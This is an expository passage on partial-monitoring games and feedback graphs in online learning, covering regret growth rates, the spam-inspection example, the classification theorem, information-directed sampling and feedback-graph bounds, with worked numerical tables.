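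If the signals are random, a single one reveals little about their frequencies, so the algorithm updates its weights only after a block of rounds, which slows learning. Kwon and Perchet later found algorithms that avoid this slowdown (*Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, 2017). The table shows regret against the weaker benchmark, omitting logarithmic factors.

| What determines the signal | Lugosi and colleagues, fixed signals | Lugosi and colleagues, random signals | Kwon and Perchet |
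|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | √T | T^(3/4) | √T |
| Outcome and action | T^(2/3) | T^(4/5) | T^(2/3) |

No algorithm can improve on Kwon and Perchet's rates in general, but individual games can be easier. Lattimore constructed one with a best possible rate of about T^(4/7), which lies between √T and T^(2/3). In this game, the learner can find a best action by learning the sign of either of two unknown quantities. Measuring both always adds a lot of regret. Measuring just one adds little regret when both are close to zero, which is also when the learner needs the most measurements.

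## Paying to inspect: four possible growth rates of regret

The best possible regret grows as T^(2/3) in the pricing game but only as √T in apple tasting. A game with three actions shows where the difference comes from.

A spam filter can accept a message, reject it or inspect it. Accepting spam or rejecting a legitimate message adds a loss of 1. To inspect a message, the filter passes it to a reviewer, who files it correctly. This always adds a loss of c. Only an inspection reveals the right answer; accepting a message does not, unlike in apple tasting. An inspection also replaces the prediction, whereas the checks discussed earlier that added a loss were made in addition to a prediction. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses this game to introduce readers to partial monitoring.

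### Cells and neighbors

Let p be the share of spam among the messages. The average loss is p for accepting everything, 1 − p for rejecting everything and c for inspecting everything. Plotted against p, these losses form a rising line, a falling line and a horizontal line. The best action at each p is the one whose line is lowest.

| Share of spam | Loss of accepting | Loss of rejecting | Best action if c = 0.3 | Best action if c = 0.6 |
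|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | accept | accept |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | accept | accept |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | accept or inspect | accept |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | inspect | accept or reject |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | inspect or reject | reject |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | reject | reject |

The cell of an action is the set of p at which it is optimal. With c = 0.3, the cells are the intervals from 0 to 0.3 for accepting, 0.3 to 0.7 for inspecting and 0.7 to 1 for rejecting. An action is Pareto-optimal if its cell has positive length, and two Pareto-optimal actions are neighbors if their cells touch. Here inspecting is a neighbor of both other actions, but accepting and rejecting are not neighbors.

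With c = 0.6, the horizontal line lies above the point where the other two cross. Inspecting is then never optimal, so its cell is empty, and accepting and rejecting become neighbors that tie at p = 1/2. With c = 1/2, the line passes through the crossing point. Inspecting is then optimal only at p = 1/2, where it ties with accepting and rejecting, and an action that is optimal only in ties is called degenerate.

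Games with more outcomes have more dimensions. In the pricing game with three possible customer limits, the mixes of customers form a triangle. The cells are polygons that fill the triangle, and neighboring cells share an edge.

To choose between two neighbors, the learner needs to know the difference between their losses. A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate this difference for every pair of neighbors by combining signals from any actions. It is locally observable if the learner can do so for each pair using only signals from actions that are optimal wherever both neighbors are optimal.

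With c = 0.3, the expected losses of accepting and inspecting differ by p − 0.3, so the two actions tie at p = 0.3. The learner can estimate p by inspecting, which is one of the tied actions, so the game is locally observable. With c = 0.6, the expected losses of accepting and rejecting differ by 2p − 1, so these actions tie at p = 0.5. The learner must still inspect to estimate p, but inspecting is not optimal at this tie, so the game is only globally observable.

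### Cheap and expensive inspections

Let Δ be the difference in average loss between the two best actions. The learner needs about 1/Δ² inspections to tell which is better, because a share estimated from n inspections has a random error of about 1/√n.

With c = 0.3, the difficult case is a share of spam close to 30%. Inspecting is then at most Δ worse than accepting, so 1/Δ² inspections add only about 1/Δ to the regret. With c = 0.6, the difficult case is a share close to 50%, where each inspection loses at least 0.1 more than the best action. The learner can also give up on finding out, which costs at most ΔT. For a million messages, the rough figures are:

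| Δ | Inspections needed | Their cost if c = 0.3 | Their cost if c = 0.6 | Cost of never finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.0046 | 47,000 | 220 | 4,800 | 4,600 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The learner can limit its regret to about the smaller of the two amounts, and an adversary chooses the Δ that makes this smaller amount largest. With c = 0.3, this happens at Δ = 0.001, where both amounts are 1,000, or √T. Bartók and colleagues explain the rate for locally observable games in this way, since the smaller of ΔT and 1/Δ can never exceed √T. With c = 0.6, the two amounts are equal at about 4,700, and for c above 1/2 in general, they are equal at about (c − 1/2)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

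The threshold is at 1/2 because a learner can always toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept or reject a message, which gives an average loss of 1/2 per message. If c is at most 1/2, the loss from inspecting is no greater than the average loss from guessing.

### Reaching √T against an adversary

The calculation above assumes a fixed share of spam. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm called AppleTree that achieves √T regret, up to logarithms, without this assumption. It splits the inspection game into two games of the apple-tasting type. In one, the learner can only accept or inspect, and in the other, only inspect or reject. Each game has one action that reveals the answer and one that doesn't, so a bandit algorithm keeps its regret to order √T.

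The learner plays one of these smaller games at a time and keeps estimating the share of spam so far. With c = 0.3, it moves to the inspect-or-reject game when the estimate rises above 57%, and back when it falls below 43%. Inspecting is optimal when the share of spam is between 30% and 70%, and both smaller games include it, so the learner does not need to switch at exactly the right moment. Because the estimate is an average over all rounds so far, it changes more and more slowly, and the learner switches at most on the order of ln T times.

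After each switch, the learner restarts the algorithm for the game it enters. Without these restarts, an adversary could make the share of spam oscillate between the two limits so that the inspect-or-reject algorithm ran only while legitimate messages were arriving. If every message after the halfway point were then spam, that algorithm would take too long to shift from inspecting to rejecting.

AppleTree does not cover c = 1/2, where inspecting is degenerate. Antos and colleagues could show only that regret in such games lies between √T and T^(2/3). Exponential weights over the Pareto-optimal actions would never inspect, and adding inspections at a fixed rate either adds too much regret or reveals too little.

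Lattimore and Szepesvári solved this by moving equal amounts of probability from accepting and rejecting to inspecting. This does not change the expected loss, because on any message one guess loses 1 and the other 0, and their average of 1/2 equals the loss from inspecting. If the weights are 90% for accepting and 10% for rejecting, their rule moves about 1.7 percentage points from each and inspects 3.3% of messages. As the weight on one guess approaches 100%, the rate of inspection falls in proportion to the weight on the other. The learner adds a small amount of forced exploration, and its regret is of order √T.

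### Why expensive inspections cost T^(2/3)

For c above 1/2, no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this for c = 1, and Antos and colleagues extended the proof to every two-outcome game with the same structure. For the inspection game, the proof compares two cases. The share of spam is 1/2 + δ in one, where rejecting is best, and 1/2 − δ in the other, where accepting is best. In both cases, compared with the right guess, a wrong guess loses 2δ more on average and an inspection loses c − 1/2 + δ more.

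Let n be the average number of inspections in the world where the learner inspects less.

1. Only inspected messages help to tell the worlds apart. The relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one observation distinguishes two distributions, is about 8δ² per inspection. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given behavior can then differ between the worlds by at most 2δ√n.
2. A learner that behaves almost identically in both worlds must be wrong in one of them. Adding up the two worlds, it makes at least T − n − 2δT√n wrong guesses.
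3. Averaged over the two worlds, the regret is therefore at least

   (c − 1/2 + δ)n + δ(T − n − 2δT√n) = (c − 1/2)n + δT(1 − 2δ√n)

The term (c − 1/2)n is the cost of inspecting, and the rest is the cost of guessing wrong. The adversary sets δ = ((c − 1/2)/(4T))^(1/3). Whatever n the learner chooses, the sum is then at least

0.47 × (c − 1/2)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For c = 0.6 and a million messages, the adversary uses shares of 50.3% and 49.7%, and the regret is at least about 2,200. The formula reaches this minimum at about 7,300 inspections. With fewer, the learner would guess wrong too often, and with more, the inspections themselves would add too much regret.

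A simple learner comes within a factor of about five. It inspects each message with probability 0.6% and runs exponential weights on importance-weighted losses. The bound for random checks, with the sharper constant, gives a regret of at most about 11,200, including 3,700 from the 6,200 inspections.

### Low regret can require many inspections

A regret guarantee does not limit the number of inspections when the loss c per inspection is small. Suppose c = 0.1 and 30% of a million messages are spam. Accepting everything loses 300,000, rejecting everything loses 700,000 and inspecting everything loses 100,000. Inspecting every message is therefore the best fixed action, and a learner that does so makes a million inspections with zero regret. The guarantee is of no use to staff who can read only ten thousand messages.

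Low regret rules out frequent inspection only if inspecting is clearly worse than another action. If 5% of the messages are spam, accepting everything loses 50,000 in total, and each inspection loses 0.05 more than accepting. A learner with an expected regret of 1,000 then makes at most 20,000 inspections on average.

The price c must therefore reflect both reviewers' wages and their scarcity. An organization with a fixed limit on reviews needs either a higher c or a separate budget of checks.

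### The classification theorem

Regret in the inspection game can grow at any of four rates, depending on c. By the classification theorem, regret in every game with finitely many actions and outcomes grows at one of these four rates.

| Type | Condition | Best possible regret | Inspection game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | one action is optimal for every mix of outcomes | 0 | c = 0 |
| Easy | locally observable, but not trivial | √T | c above 0 and at most 1/2 |
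| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | c above 1/2 |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T | inspecting is impossible |

No finite game has a rate between these four, such as T^(3/5). The rates describe how regret grows with T in a fixed game. When c is only slightly above 1/2, the factor (c − 1/2)^(1/3) is small, so regret in a short run can be close to that of an easy game.

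The theorem explains the rates of the earlier problems. Apple tasting is easy because it has only two actions, both Pareto-optimal, and accepting reveals the outcome. The pricing game is hard because $10 and $30 are neighbors, and comparing them requires posting $20, which is not optimal where they tie. The general forecaster guarantees only T^(2/3) regret for apple tasting because it uses only global observability.

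The proof took about 17 years, starting in 2001 with Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's condition for hopeless games. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked which of the other games allow regret to grow more slowly than T^(2/3). Antos and colleagues answered this for games with two outcomes, except for degenerate ones such as the game with c = 1/2.

Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári then introduced the condition of local observability and extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes when the outcomes are independent random draws. They conjectured that the classification also holds when an adversary chooses the outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin proved this with an algorithm called NeighborhoodWatch, which runs exponential weights separately over each action and its neighbors.

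The 2018 paper by Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the theorem by including degenerate games. It also corrected a mistake in the earlier proofs, which had exchanged an expectation and a maximum. At that point, the upper bounds for easy games still contained logarithms of T or constants that could be arbitrarily large even for small games.

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) removed the logarithm and, for nondegenerate easy games, the arbitrarily large constants. Their proof first assumes that the learner knows the probability of each sequence of outcomes, and shows that for any such probabilities some learner has low average regret. A minimax theorem then implies that there is a single learner with equally low regret on every sequence. The proof does not construct this learner, but the same researchers later gave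 an algorithm with matching bounds.

### Information-directed sampling

AppleTree and NeighborhoodWatch depend on the structure of the cells. Information-directed sampling does not explicitly use this structure, and it works for both easy and hard games. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) prove in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that the method achieves nearly the best rate in every game with finitely many actions, as long as the unknown parameters stay fixed over time.

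In each round, the algorithm calculates two numbers for every action:

- The gap is the most that the action could lose relative to the best one, given the range of parameters that fits the observations so far.
- The information gain measures how much the signal should reduce the uncertainty. In the inspection game, it is 0 for accepting and rejecting, and about 1/(2n) for inspecting after n earlier inspections.

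It then chooses the probabilities of the actions to minimize

(expected gap)² / (expected information gain)

In the inspection game, let a be the smaller of the gaps for accepting and rejecting, and let b be the gap for inspecting. The solution is to inspect with probability a/(b − a), or always if b is less than 2a. When the learner doesn't inspect, it makes the guess with the smaller gap.

Suppose c = 0.6 and the share of spam appears to be between 45% and 53%. Accepting could be up to 0.06 worse than rejecting (at 53%), while rejecting could be up to 0.10 worse than accepting and inspecting up to 0.15 worse (both at 45%). The learner inspects with probability 0.06/(0.15 − 0.06), or 67%, and otherwise accepts. Once the range has narrowed to between 49.2% and 50.5%, accepting could be only up to 0.01 worse than rejecting, and inspecting up to 0.108 worse than accepting, so the learner inspects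 only 10% of messages.

With c = 0.3 and a range from 25% to 33%, accepting has a gap of 0.03 and inspecting has a gap of 0.05, so the learner inspects every message. When the whole range lies below 30%, accepting has no gap, and the learner stops inspecting. The learner widens the range slightly as the run gets longer, to keep the total chance of an error small, so it may occasionally start inspecting again.

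The regret bound follows in a few lines. Let g be the expected gap in a round, I the expected information gain, and Ψ = g²/I their ratio, so that g = √(Ψ × I). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

sum of the gaps ≤ √((sum of Ψ) × (sum of I))

The total information gain grows only as ln T, because each new answer adds less than the one before. In the inspection game, the total is about 7 over a million rounds. If Ψ stays below a constant, the sum of the gaps and the regret are both of order √T, up to logarithms.

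Local observability keeps Ψ bounded. With c = 0.3, the range has a width of order 1/√n after n inspections. When the learner is undecided between accepting and inspecting, an inspection loses at most about this width, so its squared gap and its information gain are both of order 1/n. The algorithm minimizes the ratio of the two, so its ratio is no larger than it would be if it inspected every time.

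With c = 0.6, inspecting keeps a gap of at least 0.1 however narrow the range is, and Ψ grows. The cubed ratio g³/I, however, stays bounded apart from logarithms. With the inspection probability above, the expected gap is 2a and the information gain is about a/(2n(b − a)), so

g³/I = 16na²(b − a)

Since a² is of order 1/n, the factors of n cancel. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives regret of order T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know which kind of game it is playing, because the probabilities that minimize the squared ratio also bring the cubed ratio within a factor of two of its minimum.

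Two common methods fail in this game. An optimistic learner chooses an action that would be best under the most favorable plausible parameters. Thompson sampling draws plausible parameters at random and chooses the action that is best for them. With c = 0.6, inspecting is not best for any parameters, so neither method ever inspects or learns anything.

### Linear games and rankings

Finite games become unmanageable when there are many outcomes. In a trial of 20 treatments that can each succeed or fail, an outcome specifies the result of every treatment, so the loss matrix has 2^20, or about a million, columns. The linear model of Kirschner and colleagues describes the same problem with 20 unknown success rates. In general, each action's reward is a weighted sum of the unknown parameters, with a known list of weights, and another list or matrix of weights determines its signal. If the reward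 and the signal use the same weights, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit.

The four growth rates remain the same in this model, up to logarithmic factors. In one easy game, the learner chooses two options and receives both rewards, observing only the difference between them. It can never find out how good any single option is, but it can find the best one from the differences.

The observability conditions also apply to larger problems, such as ranking. Suppose a search engine ranks three documents, A, B and C, and its loss is the sum of the positions of the relevant ones. The expected loss is linear in the three documents' unknown probabilities of being relevant. Users judge only the top k results.

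When k = 1, A is the most relevant document, and B and C are equally relevant, ABC and ACB are the only optimal rankings. Both reveal only whether A is relevant. To compare B with C, the search engine must put one of them first, and any such ranking is suboptimal. The game is globally but not locally observable, so regret grows as T^(2/3).

With k = 2, the ranking ABC reveals the relevance of B, and ACB reveals the relevance of C. The same is true of every other pair of neighbors, so the game becomes easy. For longer lists, the same argument requires judgments on all documents except the last.

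The growth rate also depends on how the loss is defined. Many measures of ranking quality are normalized, for example by dividing the sum of positions by the number of relevant documents. The loss then depends on how often documents are relevant together. The learner can never estimate this from judgments on only the top result, so the game becomes hopeless.

The regret guarantee of Kirschner and colleagues requires fixed parameters. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, let an adversary choose new parameters in every round and obtain the same rates of √T and T^(2/3). Their learner starts from exponential weights over the Pareto-optimal actions. Before each decision, it solves a convex optimization problem to find better probabilities, balancing the extra loss from exploring against the errors in its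 loss estimates. This method is called exploration by optimization, and earlier versions also had to search over all possible ways of estimating the losses, which was impractical in linear games.

Their bounds also show how much signal quality matters within a class. In one example, the learner observes 90% of the average loss of all actions plus 10% of the loss of its own action, so a difference between two actions appears in the signals at a tenth of its true size. The game is still easy, but the constant in the bound is larger than with ordinary bandit feedback, and it grows as the weight on the learner's own action shrinks.

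The limit of four rates depends on the linear structure. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a result by Lattimore that, with infinitely many outcomes and no such structure, for every exponent between 1/2 and 1 there is a game whose regret grows as T raised to that exponent.

### Using the features of each message

In the inspection game, the benchmark is the same decision for every message. In practice, a filter sees the text, and the probability of spam may be 1% for one message and 50% for another. The contextual version compares the learner with the best decision for each message given its features. With c = 0.3, the best decision is to inspect only when the probability of spam is between 30% and 70%, which can be a small share of messages.

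Earlier methods for this setting either assumed a specific kind of model, such as a generalized linear one, or had to solve a problem in each round that has no known efficient algorithm. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with any prediction model that has a suitable accuracy guarantee. The model estimates the probability of spam, and a simple formula turns the resulting losses into probabilities for the three actions.

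For easy games, the formula is inverse gap weighting, which was already in use for bandits. Each action except the one with the lowest estimated loss receives the probability

1 / (number of actions + κ × estimated extra loss)

and the best one receives the rest. The number κ controls exploration and grows with √T. With c = 0.3 and κ = 100, the probabilities are:

| Estimated probability of spam | Accept | Inspect | Reject |
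|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.4% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 28% | 77.9% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 91.3% | 4.3% |

The learner thus inspects more often when a message is close to the boundary between accepting and inspecting. The formula works because inspecting lies between the other two actions. Whenever accepting looks best, inspecting has a lower estimated loss than rejecting, so the formula gives it more probability. The learner is therefore always at least as likely to inspect as to choose the alternative that inspecting helps it assess.

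In hard games this is not true, since inspecting can have the highest loss. In these games, the learner usually chooses the action that looks best and spreads the small remaining probability evenly over all actions. If one of a finite set of candidate models is correct, regret is of order √(T ln(number of models)) in easy games and T^(2/3) × (ln(number of models))^(1/3) in hard ones. If the messages are independent draws, a variant needs to refit the model only about ln T times.

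Balagopalan and colleagues tested the method on simulated inspection games with ten features, 3,000 rounds and values of c from 0.1 to 0.45. Its total loss was lower than that of a learner that explores only at the start and that of an earlier method based on confidence intervals. A randomized version of the earlier method did about as well but requires more computation. In these simulations the features completely determined the right answer, so a perfect learner would never inspect.

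They also applied it to choosing between two language models. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered 12,648 yes-or-no questions, and the learner decided whether to pay 1 for the answer of a larger model, Llama-2-13B. It found out whether the two models' answers matched only if it paid. With penalties between 1.8 and 3.3 for a mismatch, the new method had a lower average cost than the confidence-interval method. Learners that explored only at the start were competitive despite their worse guarantee. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions relative to the 138 features.

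In both experiments, they chose the best of several settings for each method after seeing the results. In the language-model test, the larger model's answer counted as correct even when it was wrong, so the costs measure disagreement between the models rather than actual errors.

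## Feedback graphs: one check that reveals related losses

An inspection reveals the loss of every action, while bandit feedback reveals the loss of only one. Many checks reveal the losses of several actions but not all. Suppose a company answers each customer message with one of 100 reply templates, divided into ten groups of ten. Templates in the same group offer the same solution in different words. To check a reply, a reviewer has to find out whether its solution fits the customer's problem. The reviewer can then score the other nine templates in the group with little extra work, but still knows nothing about the remaining 90.

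A feedback graph, which Mannor and Shamir introduced in 2011, represents such situations. It has a point for each of the K actions, and an arrow from a to b means that playing a reveals the loss of b. A self-loop, an arrow from an action to itself, means that the learner sees the loss of the action it plays. A graph whose only arrows are the K self-loops describes bandit feedback, and a graph with every possible arrow describes full information. The template graph consists of ten clusters, with every possible arrow inside each cluster and none between them.

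### Independence and domination

In the following graph, the arrows run in both directions between adjacent actions, and every action also has a self-loop:

A ⇄ B ⇄ C ⇄ D ⇄ E

The independence number α is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrow between any two of them, ignoring self-loops. Here α = 3, because A, C and E reveal nothing about one another, and any four actions include two joined by an arrow. In the template graph, α = 10, since such a set can contain at most one template from each group. With bandit feedback, α equals the number of actions, and with full information it is 1.

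Now remove the self-loops of A, C and E:

| Action | Losses it reveals |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, D |
| D | C, D, E |
| E | D |

An action is observable if at least one arrow leads to it. It is strongly observable if it has a self-loop or if every other action reveals its loss. B and D have self-loops, so they are strongly observable. A, C and E are only weakly observable. For example, only playing B reveals the loss of A.

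The weak domination number δ is the size of the smallest set of actions that together reveal the losses of all weakly observable actions. Here δ = 2, because B and D reveal the losses of A, C and E, and no single action reveals all three.

### Three growth rates

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) proves that these two numbers determine the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, when T is at least K³.

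| Graph | Condition | Best possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | every action is strongly observable | √(αT) |
| Weakly observable | every action is observable, but at least one only weakly | δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
| Unobservable | no arrow leads to some action | T |

For a million messages and 100 templates, T equals K³. If a check scores a whole group, the rate is √(10T), or about 3,200. If it scores only the template the company used, the rate is √(100T), or 10,000. A company with single-template checks would need ten times as many messages to reach the same regret per message.

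Removing just two arrows from a feedback graph can change how fast regret grows. With 100 actions, full information corresponds to 10,000 arrows. If one action, X, loses its self-loop and the arrow from another action, Y, the best possible regret rises from order √T to order T^(2/3). Playing X or Y now reveals nothing about X's loss, so when the two are nearly tied for best, the learner has to play a third action to compare them, and that action may be much worse.

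The three types of graph correspond to types of partial monitoring games. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that, when all of a graph's arrows run both ways, strongly observable graphs give locally observable games and weakly observable graphs give games that are only globally observable.

### The algorithm

Alon and colleagues reach the rates for observable graphs with the algorithm Exp3.G. Like the forecaster for the pricing game, it combines exponential weights with importance weighting and reserves a share γ of the probability for forced exploration. It spreads this share evenly over an exploration set, which contains all actions if the graph is strongly observable. For a weakly observable graph, the set is a smallest set of actions that reveals all the weakly observable ones, such as B and D in the example above.

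The graph also determines the loss estimates. To estimate the loss of action i, the learner divides the observed loss by P(i), the probability of seeing that loss in this round. P(i) is the sum of the probabilities of all actions that reveal i.

Suppose the learner uses a template with probability 5%, and the template's group of ten has a total probability of 30%. With bandit feedback, an observed loss of 1 would count as 1/0.05 = 20. With group feedback, the learner sees this template's loss whenever it uses any template in the group, so the loss counts as only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

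### Why the independence number limits the variance

In the regret proof for exponential weights, the errors of the estimates enter through a sum over all actions. Each action contributes its probability times the mean square of its estimate. With p(i) as the probability of playing action i, this sum is at most

Σᵢ p(i) / P(i)

With full information, P(i) is always 1 and the sum is 1. With bandit feedback, P(i) equals p(i), so each action contributes 1 and the sum is K. In the template graph, P(i) is the total probability of the template's group, so the ten templates in each group together contribute 1, and the sum is 10.

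The same limit holds for any graph in which every action has a self-loop and all arrows run both ways. Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give a short proof:

1. Pick the action v with the smallest P(v), and remove it together with all the actions linked to it.
2. Each removed action i has P(i) ≥ P(v), and the probabilities of the removed actions add up to at most P(v). Together they contributed at most 1 to the sum.
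3. Repeat this with the remaining actions until none are left.

No two of the picked actions share an arrow, so there are at most α of them, and the sum is at most α. Without any forced exploration, the usual calculation then gives

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηαT/2

which is √(2αT ln K) at the best η. For the templates, this bound is about 9,600, compared with 30,300 for bandit feedback.

The calculation also covers a company that checks only m of its T replies at random. The learner then divides each observed loss by the audit rate as well, and the bound becomes T√(2α ln K / m). With 10,000 checks on a million messages, it depends on what a check reveals:

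| A check scores | α | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 templates | 1 | 30,300 |
| the group of ten | 10 | 96,000 |
| one template | 100 | 303,000 |

Group scoring is therefore worth as much as making ten times as many single-template checks.

When arrows run in only one direction, the sum can be much larger than α. Suppose a factory chooses how long to inspect each machine, from 1 to 100 minutes. A 40-minute inspection reveals what any shorter one would have found, but not what a longer one would. Any two inspection lengths share an arrow, so α = 1. But if the factory chooses each length half as often as the next shorter one, P(i) is about twice p(i) for nearly every length, and the sum is about 50. This requires probabilities as small as 2^(−99). Forced exploration prevents such small probabilities, and Alon and colleagues show that the sum then exceeds α by at most a logarithmic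 factor.

### Actions that hide their own loss

Alon and colleagues also consider learners that do not see the loss of their own decision. Their example is a police officer who stands at one of K locations each day and later receives a report of all crimes. The report shows the officer the result for every location except the chosen one, because if no crime happened there, nobody knows whether the officer prevented one. The feedback graph for this problem is strongly observable, with α = 1, and Exp3.G has a regret of at most 5√(T ln K), which is the same order as with full information.

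If an action's loss is revealed only when the learner plays a different action, a learner that plays it 99% of the time sees its loss in only 1% of rounds, so the estimates of that loss can be very large. As in apple tasting, these large estimates do little harm, because the action already has nearly all the weight.

Apple tasting belongs to the same type. Accepting an item reveals the losses of both actions, and rejecting it reveals neither. Rejecting has no self-loop, but accepting, the only other action, reveals its loss, so the graph is strongly observable and allows regret of order √T.

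A separate inspect action makes the graph weakly observable. Neither accepting nor rejecting reveals anything, and δ = 1 because inspecting reveals everything. Exp3.G then inspects in a fraction γ of rounds. It balances exploration against estimation error as the forecaster for the pricing game does, but here the mean square of an estimate can be as large as δ/γ. The main terms of the regret bound sum to 3(δ ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Suppose the company's only feedback came from an expert panel that scores all 100 templates on each message it receives, with a loss of 1 per message sent to it. The learner would send the panel about 1.7% of a million messages, and its regret bound would be about 50,000.

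The lower bound for weakly observable graphs uses the same trade-off as the lower bound for inspections that incur a large loss. The adversary chooses nearly tied actions so that almost every one needs a separate action to reveal it, and it gives these revealing actions a loss of 1. Finding the best action then incurs about δ times as much loss as it would with a single revealing action, which multiplies the rate by δ^(1/3).

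The inspection game allows regret of order √T when the loss from inspecting is at most 1/2, but the graph theorem gives T^(2/3) whatever that loss is. The graph specifies only which losses the learner sees, so the theorem has to cover any losses between 0 and 1. In the inspection game, the learner also knows the loss from inspecting and that exactly one of accepting and rejecting is wrong.

### Between bandits and full information

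The theorem of Alon and colleagues leaves logarithmic factors open. Full information has a best possible regret of order √(T ln K), and bandit feedback has √(KT), without a logarithm. The bound √(αT ln K) for general graphs is therefore too high when α is close to K. For graphs whose arrows all run both ways, Eldowa and colleagues lowered it to

2√(eαT(2 + ln(K/α)))

if every action has a self-loop. The logarithm disappears when α = K. Their learner replaces exponential weights with a rule based on Tsallis entropy, under which an action's probability falls more slowly as its estimated loss grows. A parameter q sets how slowly. It is 1/2 for bandit feedback and moves towards 1 as α becomes smaller relative to K.

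They also proved that a logarithmic factor is unavoidable whenever α is less than K. If α is at least 2 and the run is long enough, there are sequences of losses and changing graphs on which every learner has regret of at least √(αT log_α K)/(18√2). But this lower bound grows more slowly than their upper bound for most values of α. Eldowa and colleagues cite a later result that closes the gap for fixed graphs made of separate clusters, such as the template graph.

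The new bound has a better growth rate, but for the templates it is about 21,600, more than twice the 9,600 from exponential weights, because its constants are larger.

### Runs that are short for the size of the graph

Mannor and Shamir proved that regret is at least 0.06√(αT) in the worst case, but only for T ≥ 374α³. That is 374,000 rounds when α = 10 and 374 million when α = 100. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Kocák and Carpentier, 2023) showed that learners can sometimes do much better in shorter runs.

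In the main example, one action is a hub that reveals all losses, and every other action reveals only its own. Suppose the company has 1,000 templates and each check scores one of them, but an expert panel can score all 1,000 at a loss of 1. Then α = 1,000, and √(αT) is about 31,600 for a million messages. A learner that uses the panel for exploration has regret of order T^(2/3), or 10,000. Algorithms designed for the rate √(αT) neglect the panel because it looks like a bad action. The two rates do not become equal until T = α³, which is a billion messages.

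For the general case, Kocák and Carpentier define a quantity R* in three steps:

1. Take any set of actions that might all be nearly optimal.
2. Split it into a part that the learner explores by playing actions in the set and a part that it explores from outside. If the first part requires d₁ different actions and the second requires d₂, the cost is the larger of √(d₁T) and d₂^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Choose the split with the lowest cost.
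3. R* is the highest such cost over all sets.

The best possible regret is of order R*, up to logarithmic factors, for every graph with self-loops and every T. If the company adds 50 templates that the panel cannot score, the rate rises from 10,000 to about 17,000, still well below √(1,050T), or 32,400.

The general algorithm's guarantee has little numerical value because its constant is 240,000 times several powers of the logarithm of the number of actions. For a million rounds, the bound is far above the trivial limit of T. The hub example does not depend on this constant. If the losses are independent random draws, it is enough to play the hub about T^(2/3) times and then keep the action with the lowest average loss.

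### When the best action has a low loss

With a fixed budget of random checks, regret is lower when the best expert makes few errors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, proved the corresponding result for strongly observable graphs. If L* is the total loss of the best action, the regret is at most of order

√(αL*) + α

apart from logarithmic factors. If the best template fails on 50,000 of a million messages, √(αL*) is about 710, compared with 3,200 for √(αT).

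The best earlier bound of this kind depended on the number of clusters needed to cover the graph, where all arrows inside a cluster run both ways. The templates need only ten clusters, so the earlier bound already gave the same rate as the new one for them. The inspection lengths need 100 clusters, although α = 1. With L* = 50,000, the earlier bound is of order √(100L*), or about 2,200, which is worse than the 1,000 from √(αT). The new bound is of order √L*, or about 220.

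To obtain a regret bound in terms of L*, Zhang and colleagues change the sampling distribution. The learner starts from exponential weights and multiplies each probability by roughly P(i)/(P(i) + η), which reduces the probability of actions whose losses it seldom sees. This also changes every P(i), so the learner repeats the calculation until the probabilities settle. In each round, estimation errors then add at most a small multiple of the learner's own loss to the regret bound, so they add little over a run with low losses. For weakly observable graphs, earlier work had shown that no learner can achieve such a bound.

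### Links that appear at random

The graph may change from round to round. In strongly observable graphs this does little harm, because Alon and colleagues can replace α with its average, even if the learner sees each graph only after its decision. In weakly observable graphs, a learner that sees the graph only after its decision has to guess which action will be revealing, and the best possible rate rises from δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) to K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With 100 actions and δ = 1, the second rate is about 4.6 times the first.

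*Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) studies graphs in which each arrow appears independently in every round, with its own fixed but unknown probability. Its example is a sensor network, where the sensor that the learner reads may not have received the other sensors' readings. The learner can ignore all arrows that appear with probability below some threshold ε. If the remaining graph is strongly observable with independence number α(ε), the regret is of order √(α(ε)T/ε). Choosing ε to minimize this gives the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

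Suppose the reviewer always scores the template that the company used and scores each of the other nine in the group with probability 25%. Using these extra scores gives √((10/0.25) × T) = √(40T), or about 6,300 for a million messages, while ignoring them gives 10,000. At a probability of 5%, using them would give √(200T), or about 14,100, so under this rule the company would ignore them. The two options are equal at a probability of 10%.

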